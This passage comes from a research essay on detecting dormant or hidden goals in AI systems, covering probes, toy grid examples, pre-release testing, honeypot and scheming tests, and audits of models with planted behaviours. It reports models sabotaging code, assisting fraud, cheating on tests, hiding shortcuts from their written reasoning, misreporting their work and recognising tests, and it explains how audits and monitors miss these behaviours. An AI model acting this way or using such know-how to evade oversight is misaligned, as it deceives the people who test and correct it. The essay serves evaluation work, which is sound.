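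Other probes predicted up to ten future moves at once, so that an early prediction couldn't help with a later one. The best got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. The best result for getting all of the first five moves right was 7.3%, from activations before reasoning. Random guessing would do this about 0.1% of the time. A fairer baseline might be choosing at random between the two directions that lead towards the goal, which would succeed about 3% of the time ($0.5^5$). The activations seem to contain a plan, but only a rough one beyond the next move or two.

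The interventions worked much less well than those in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the model or the goal and had no optimal first move in common. They copied activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's action in 456 attempts. Copying every layer did, but only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so this doesn't reveal much about where the model represents its goal. The probes show that information about the goal is present, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses the map the probes recovered.

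### Would a dormant goal leave a trace?

In these experiments, every network was performing the task that the researchers were studying. But the seeking policy never moves on the training grids without a lever. If a tester trained Bush and colleagues' probes on those grids, the correct answer for every square except the agent's own would be "never". The probes would learn to always give that answer, and they would be perfectly accurate for both the seeking policy and the idle policy.

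A single unit in a network shows how a goal can be in the weights without affecting the activations. Let $L$ be 1 if the picture contains a lever and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the unit computes

$$h=\max(0,\,L-0.5)$$

and that the network adds $10h$ to its score for moving up. In training, $h$ is always zero and the unit has no effect. When a lever appears, $h$ becomes 0.5 and the score rises by 5. If the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its score, the odds of moving up rather than staying put increase by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. The weight of 10 was there throughout, but a tester who recorded activations during training would have seen only a unit that was always zero.

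Further training without levers would not remove the goal. The learning algorithm changes that weight in proportion to $h$, so the weight stays the same while $h$ is zero, unless the algorithm also gradually shrinks all weights. For the same reason, training without levers could not have created this unit's response to them. The response would have to come from earlier training, as the language model's response to keys probably did, or from features that levers share with things the network saw in training.

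Mechanistic tests have an advantage over behavioural ones because a plan may be visible inside the network before the system acts on it. Bush and colleagues found plans in their network even when they showed it Sokoban boards without the player, where no move was possible. A tester who suspects that levers matter to a system can show its network a picture of one and look for a plan. But the tester has to think of levers first, as in a behavioural test, and the probes must be designed to detect the right thing. The probes that recovered the language model's map had no category for keys, so they couldn't have identified a key as something that attracted the model.

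Examining the weights avoids having to guess the trigger. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues point out that an analysis of weights applies to all inputs, whereas many explanations of language models hold only for the prompt studied. But weights are difficult to interpret. Even in the Sokoban network, the researchers inspected every channel by hand and could not interpret 21 of the 96. An active goal might be easier to find in the network's activations, but a dormant one has no activity to examine.

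Their work does suggest a way to narrow the search. They traced how the weights turn the colours in a picture into the start of a path, and found that boxes and targets start paths. A tester could use the same weights to check whether other objects, including ones absent from training, would also start a path. If a lever did, the tester would have found the dormant goal without suspecting levers. This approach needs a planner that researchers already understand, and a network trained only on grids where it should stay put may not have a planner. A system trained on many tasks is more likely to use the same planner for all of them, but nobody has yet described a planner in a large language model as fully as the one in the Sokoban network.

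## Which tests could be run before a system is released?

A developer worried about dormant goals can turn the definitions into a five-step procedure: list the goals the system might have, vary the environment while keeping the task equally difficult, change the effects of the system's actions, add opportunities that training lacked, and inspect the network. Each step requires a different kind of access and can mislead the developer in a different way.

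### From a list of goals to the network's weights

The list of candidate goals should come partly from the training records. It should include anything that always accompanied reward in training, such as the wall beside the coin in CoinRun, and aims that would help with many others, such as gaining access to more computers. Nothing in the training grids would suggest a lever, so a developer would have to think of it by considering where the system will be used. A developer can make the list without access to the system. The list gives no result by itself, but later tests will probably miss any goal left off it.

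The developer then varies the environment without making the task harder, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* did by reflecting and rotating grids. The two wall layouts on the lever grid are an example. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal from the start to the lever moves the walls from column 2 to row 2, and the only shortest path still takes eight moves, so the reflex policy can't be failing in one layout because it is harder. For this step, the developer only needs to be able to choose test environments and run the system in them. Success in every version is evidence against a memorised route or a preferred direction. If the system fails in some versions, that is evidence against the candidate goal, although the system might have the goal and lack the skill to pursue it in an unfamiliar layout.

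One test of whether a system acts for the sake of a result is to change what its actions lead to, for instance by disconnecting the lever and telling the system. The tester must be able to control the simulation and inform the system of the change. Informing it is easy with a language model but impossible with the seeking policy, whose input is only a picture of the grid. If the system stops making the trip, it was probably going because of what the lever did. If it keeps going, the test is inconclusive, partly because the system may not have believed the notice.

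These tests can reveal a dormant goal only if they give the system an opportunity to pursue it. To create that opportunity, the developer has to know what training contained and build a realistic situation that differs from it. If the system repeatedly takes the opportunity and does its assigned task less well as a result, that is the strongest behavioural evidence available that it has the goal. If it doesn't, the result covers only the opportunities the developer tried, and even for those, 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%.

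Developers have begun to run such tests. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a forum post about Google's models, describes tests modelled on honeypots, which in computer security are systems designed to lure attackers. The models get coding tasks in real internal codebases for alignment research, where the researchers planted no weaknesses. A misaligned model could use the task to tamper with a safeguard, such as the monitor that reads its reasoning, while a model that was just doing the work would have no reason to. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe other leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in scenarios constructed with a similar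 aim.

Finally, the developer can show the network a picture of a lever and look inside it for a plan before the system moves, or trace through the weights which objects would trigger a plan. Both methods require access to the weights, which outside testers usually don't have. A plan to reach the lever would be a warning even if the system never carried it out, particularly if changing the plan also changed the system's behaviour. Finding no plan is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the developer may have looked for the wrong thing.

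### Separating skill from effort

When a system does badly at a task, it may lack the skill or it may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity "to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", so a clumsy model that does its best can still get full marks:

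$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{J-J_0}{J_c-J_0}$$

Here $J$ is the model's average total reward, $J_0$ is what it would earn on average by acting at random, and $J_c$ is the highest average that any policy with the same relevant capabilities could earn. A score of 1 means the model used its capabilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

Finding out what the model could have done is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues break each task into subtasks, test the model on those separately, and simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it handled the subtasks equally well there. Their tasks use toy blocks 5 to 10 cm high. In one, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. With five blocks to choose from, the tower averages 15 cm for a random pair and 17.5 cm for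 the best pair. Suppose a model measures single blocks well enough to reach 17.2 cm but builds a tower of 16.1 cm. Its score is (16.1 − 15)/(17.2 − 15), or 0.5.

The other tasks require more planning. In one, the model knows the heights of the blocks and has to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, the model also has to build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action is replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines everything, and the model has to measure the blocks first.

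Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. Even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, though the difference was too small to be certain. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. GPT-4o built a specified tower almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the tower, and this gap lowered its score.

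The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped on the first task, but still left it well below its full capability. These models are now several generations old, so the method matters more than the particular results.

Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. They acknowledge that a low score may come from a competing goal acquired in training, such as keeping answers short. A low score could be a reason to look for another goal, but it wouldn't identify that goal. A system that deliberately did badly on the subtasks would get too high a score, because the test would underestimate its capabilities. For the goal of reaching a lever, the score on the training grids is undefined (zero divided by zero), since no policy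 can do better than random moves there.

The table compares this definition with the earlier ones.

| Definition | Access needed | Would it flag the seeking policy? | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues: an agent explains the moves better than a device | Inputs and actions; knowledge of the environment | Only on grids with a lever | The list of devices or goals is too short |
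| MacDermott and colleagues: a goal predicts the moves better than chance | Many runs; a set of candidate goals | Only on grids with a lever | The variable that matters is missing |
| Xu and Rivera: the policy is optimal for unusually many reward functions | The policy's action in every state | Unclear, even with levers | The classifier detects movement instead of a goal |
| McGregor and colleagues: some world and goal make the policy optimal | The whole policy | Yes, and the idle policy too | Every system passes |
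| Kenton and colleagues: the policy would change if actions had different effects | Control over those effects; a way to inform or retrain the system | Usually not, because the policy is frozen | The system doesn't know about the change |
| Legg and Hutter: high average reward in all computable environments | A large sample of environments | No, because it ignores reward | Rare situations have almost no weight |
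| Kosoy: few short programs serve a simple goal as well | The whole policy | Yes, in the small example | The score depends on the programming language |
| Kapelko: the goal is close to an ideal agent's | The system's reward function; the transition function | No, unless the tester already knows its goal | The ideal is poorly defined |
| Richens and colleagues: the policy encodes a world model | The ability to set the system many goals | No, because it pursues only one | Having a world model doesn't imply a dormant goal |
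| Hubinger and colleagues: the network searches using an objective inside it | Weights and activations | Only if it searches and the tester can find the objective | The system pursues its goal without searching |
| Everitt and colleagues: the system uses its full capabilities for a given goal | The ability to set tasks and subtasks | No, because nobody gave it the goal | The system hides a capability |

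Only the definitions of Kosoy and of McGregor and colleagues flag the seeking policy when the tests contain no lever. They can do so because they assume that the observer has the whole policy, including what the system would do if it saw a lever.

### Audits of models with a planted secret

Researchers can check how well a test works by hiding something in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its answers earned reward and to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model detected the objective. In another 2025 experiment, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could use only the models' inputs and outputs failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

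Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers also trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of training. The investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. It had 16 attempts per model with each set of tools.

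| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many samples of the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many answers whose opening words a helper model chose | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from a general-purpose auditing tool | 30.9% |
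| Conversation, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The hardest group had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing. Tools that examined or changed the models' internals helped with some of the easier models, but on average they made the investigator slightly less successful with the models that had the stronger training.

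An investigator can also have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model secretly cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. A tool for inspecting the model's internals detected activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Investigators therefore still need a good list of candidate goals, even when they have access to the network.

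In the hidden behaviour most like a dormant goal, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model often invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

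This method works because the model learned about the trigger in training and can reproduce it. The seeking policy's training contained no levers, so even if the policy could generate pictures of its surroundings, nothing in particular would lead it to draw one. Audits of planted behaviours may therefore overestimate how well the same tools would find a goal that generalised by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour can leave traces that are easier to read than those of a behaviour that emerged more gradually.

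An audit that finds no hidden goal should reassure a developer only a little. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden goal and that the audit never flags a model without one. A clean result then lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 4.5% if the audit detects 58% of hidden goals, and to 8% if it detects 22.2%. The assumption of no false alarms is also generous. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would flag a model without one.

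### When a system recognises the test

All the behavioural steps assume that a system acts the same way in a test as it would in use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether someone had constructed the conversation to probe the model's behaviour. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

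The main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on how often models would recognise tests without being asked, provided that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The figures also depend on the choice of transcripts. All the models tended to regard conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and differences in which model wrote the conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real transcripts. A developer who used a different mixture of conversations could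 therefore get a different ranking of models.

A model may be able to recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. But in earlier experiments that Li and colleagues cite, when researchers changed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the models' safety-related behaviour also changed. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, Anthropic says that the model often recognised tests and did not always say so. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

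Suppose the seeking policy recognised 80% of tests and went to the lever only when it didn't recognise one. If its mistakes were independent, 14 trials would give a 95% chance of seeing it go at least once. But they might not be. If a phrase in the prompt gave the test away, the system would recognise every trial that used the phrase, and repeating the test would achieve nothing. A developer would do better to vary the features that might reveal a test, just as they would vary the walls and the position of the lever.

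Recognizing a test can also make a harmless system look dangerous. In a comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a reader notes that some models acted less safely because they thought they were being tested on their ability to deceive and should pass. The reader adds that sabotage became less common when phrases such as "sandboxed environment" were removed from the prompts, so some of it may have been a response to the wording. Before concluding from a bad result that a system has a harmful goal, a developer should check whether the result persists when the prompt is reworded.

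### Goals that don't appear in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but a developer can't always learn their goals by reading it. Dragan and Popa describe a small Google training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

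Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further figures from Google's safety report. Words related to cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany cheating became 26% more common. If shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. A developer who counted only suspicious words would have thought the model was improving.

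A model's reasoning can be uninformative even if training never penalised it for mentioning harmful goals. *Why do models task game*, a forum post mainly about the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, examines cases in which models misreported their own work. Often the reasoning contained no plan to deceive, only a remark that the model would summarise what it had done. The post does not settle whether this reflects an intention to deceive or a habit that happens to produce false reports. Reasoning that mentions a harmful goal is therefore useful evidence, but the lack of such a mention is only weak evidence that the model has no harmful goal, especially if training has ever penalised such mentions.

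### Scores and legal limits for agency

Some researchers want to give each system an overall agency score, which regulators or customers could use. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) groups existing measures under five headings: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. One measure, for navigation, gives a trial 0 if the system doesn't reach its target, and otherwise divides the length of the shortest path by the length of the path the system took. The final score is the average over all trials. Over the two layouts with a lever, the seeking policy scores 1, the reflex policy 0.5 and the idle policy 0. A system that follows the left-hand wall scores 0.75, because it takes 16 moves instead of 8 in one layout. The measure needs a known target, so it can't be calculated on the training grids.

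*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scores systems from 0 to 5 on seven aspects of self-directed behaviour, including memory, social behaviour and forming goals. Each system gets one average score for when it is working on a task and another for when it is idle. To score 4 or more while idle, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test, in which the tester removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether the system still does anything that comes from its own internal state.

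| System | While working | While idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion program | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Presgraves developed Airi, did all the scoring alone, and rated the other five systems mostly from their documentation. Presgraves discloses all of this and calls the scores provisional.

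Even with independent scoring, the scale would be a poor way to find dormant goals. The Idle-Gap Test removes outside events, including the arrival of a lever, so the seeking policy would do nothing and fail. If a lever did appear while the policy was idle, its trip to the lever would count as a response to the environment and score at most 3. A companion program that sent unprompted greetings could score higher than a system that would seize a lever as soon as one appeared.

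Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would measure agency inside the network instead. They divide it into preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (working without asking for guidance) and goal persistence (continuing despite obstacles). Probes would read each of these from the model's activations, and a controller would adjust the activations $h$ at a chosen layer by

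$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

where $v$ is the direction associated with one of the three properties and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Regulators could then require tests before deployment, set lower limits for sensitive uses, and forbid systems above a certain level. Insurers could charge more for systems with higher scores.

The proposal includes no experiments, and it would face the same difficulty as other probes. The seeking policy has no obstacles to overcome while it waits for a lever, so a probe for persistence might give the same reading as for the idle policy, and the system would then pass under any legal limit. Adjusting the activations might still reduce the harm, because a less persistent system might give up if walls blocked its way to the lever. On an open grid, it would probably reach the lever anyway. A limit on agency could be worth having for other reasons, but a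 low score shouldn't exempt a system from tests that add new opportunities.

### Testing before internal use

Developers normally use a new model inside the company before they release it, where it may have access to their code, their computers and the tools that monitor it. A test just before public release would come too late if the model had a goal that depended on any of these. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing for Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in April 2026 as its most capable frontier model, before staff could use the model in tools that let it act. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card's alignment assessment, staff ran about 12 lines of investigation in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but the tests missed the model's most concerning behaviours. During such behaviour, according to the summary,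 analysis of the model's internals regularly found activity related to rule-breaking and concealment, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of it.

A large developer could probably run enough trials in a 24-hour test. By the sampling bound, about 30,000 trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. If each trial took an hour, 1,250 would have to run at once, which a large developer could manage. Designing situations that differ from training in the right ways takes longer, but much of that work can start before the model exists.

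Testing can itself be risky, because a model has to act for anyone to observe its behaviour. The break-ins by Claude models happened during cybersecurity exercises. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after those incidents. A developer can inspect a network's weights and run it on recorded inputs without giving it any means to act, so it may be worth inspecting the internals at the start of testing as well as at the end. After the first inspection, the developer could run simulations with no outside connection, and then allow internal use with limited access. Any further training changes the policy, so the developer would have to repeat the tests on the version that people will use.
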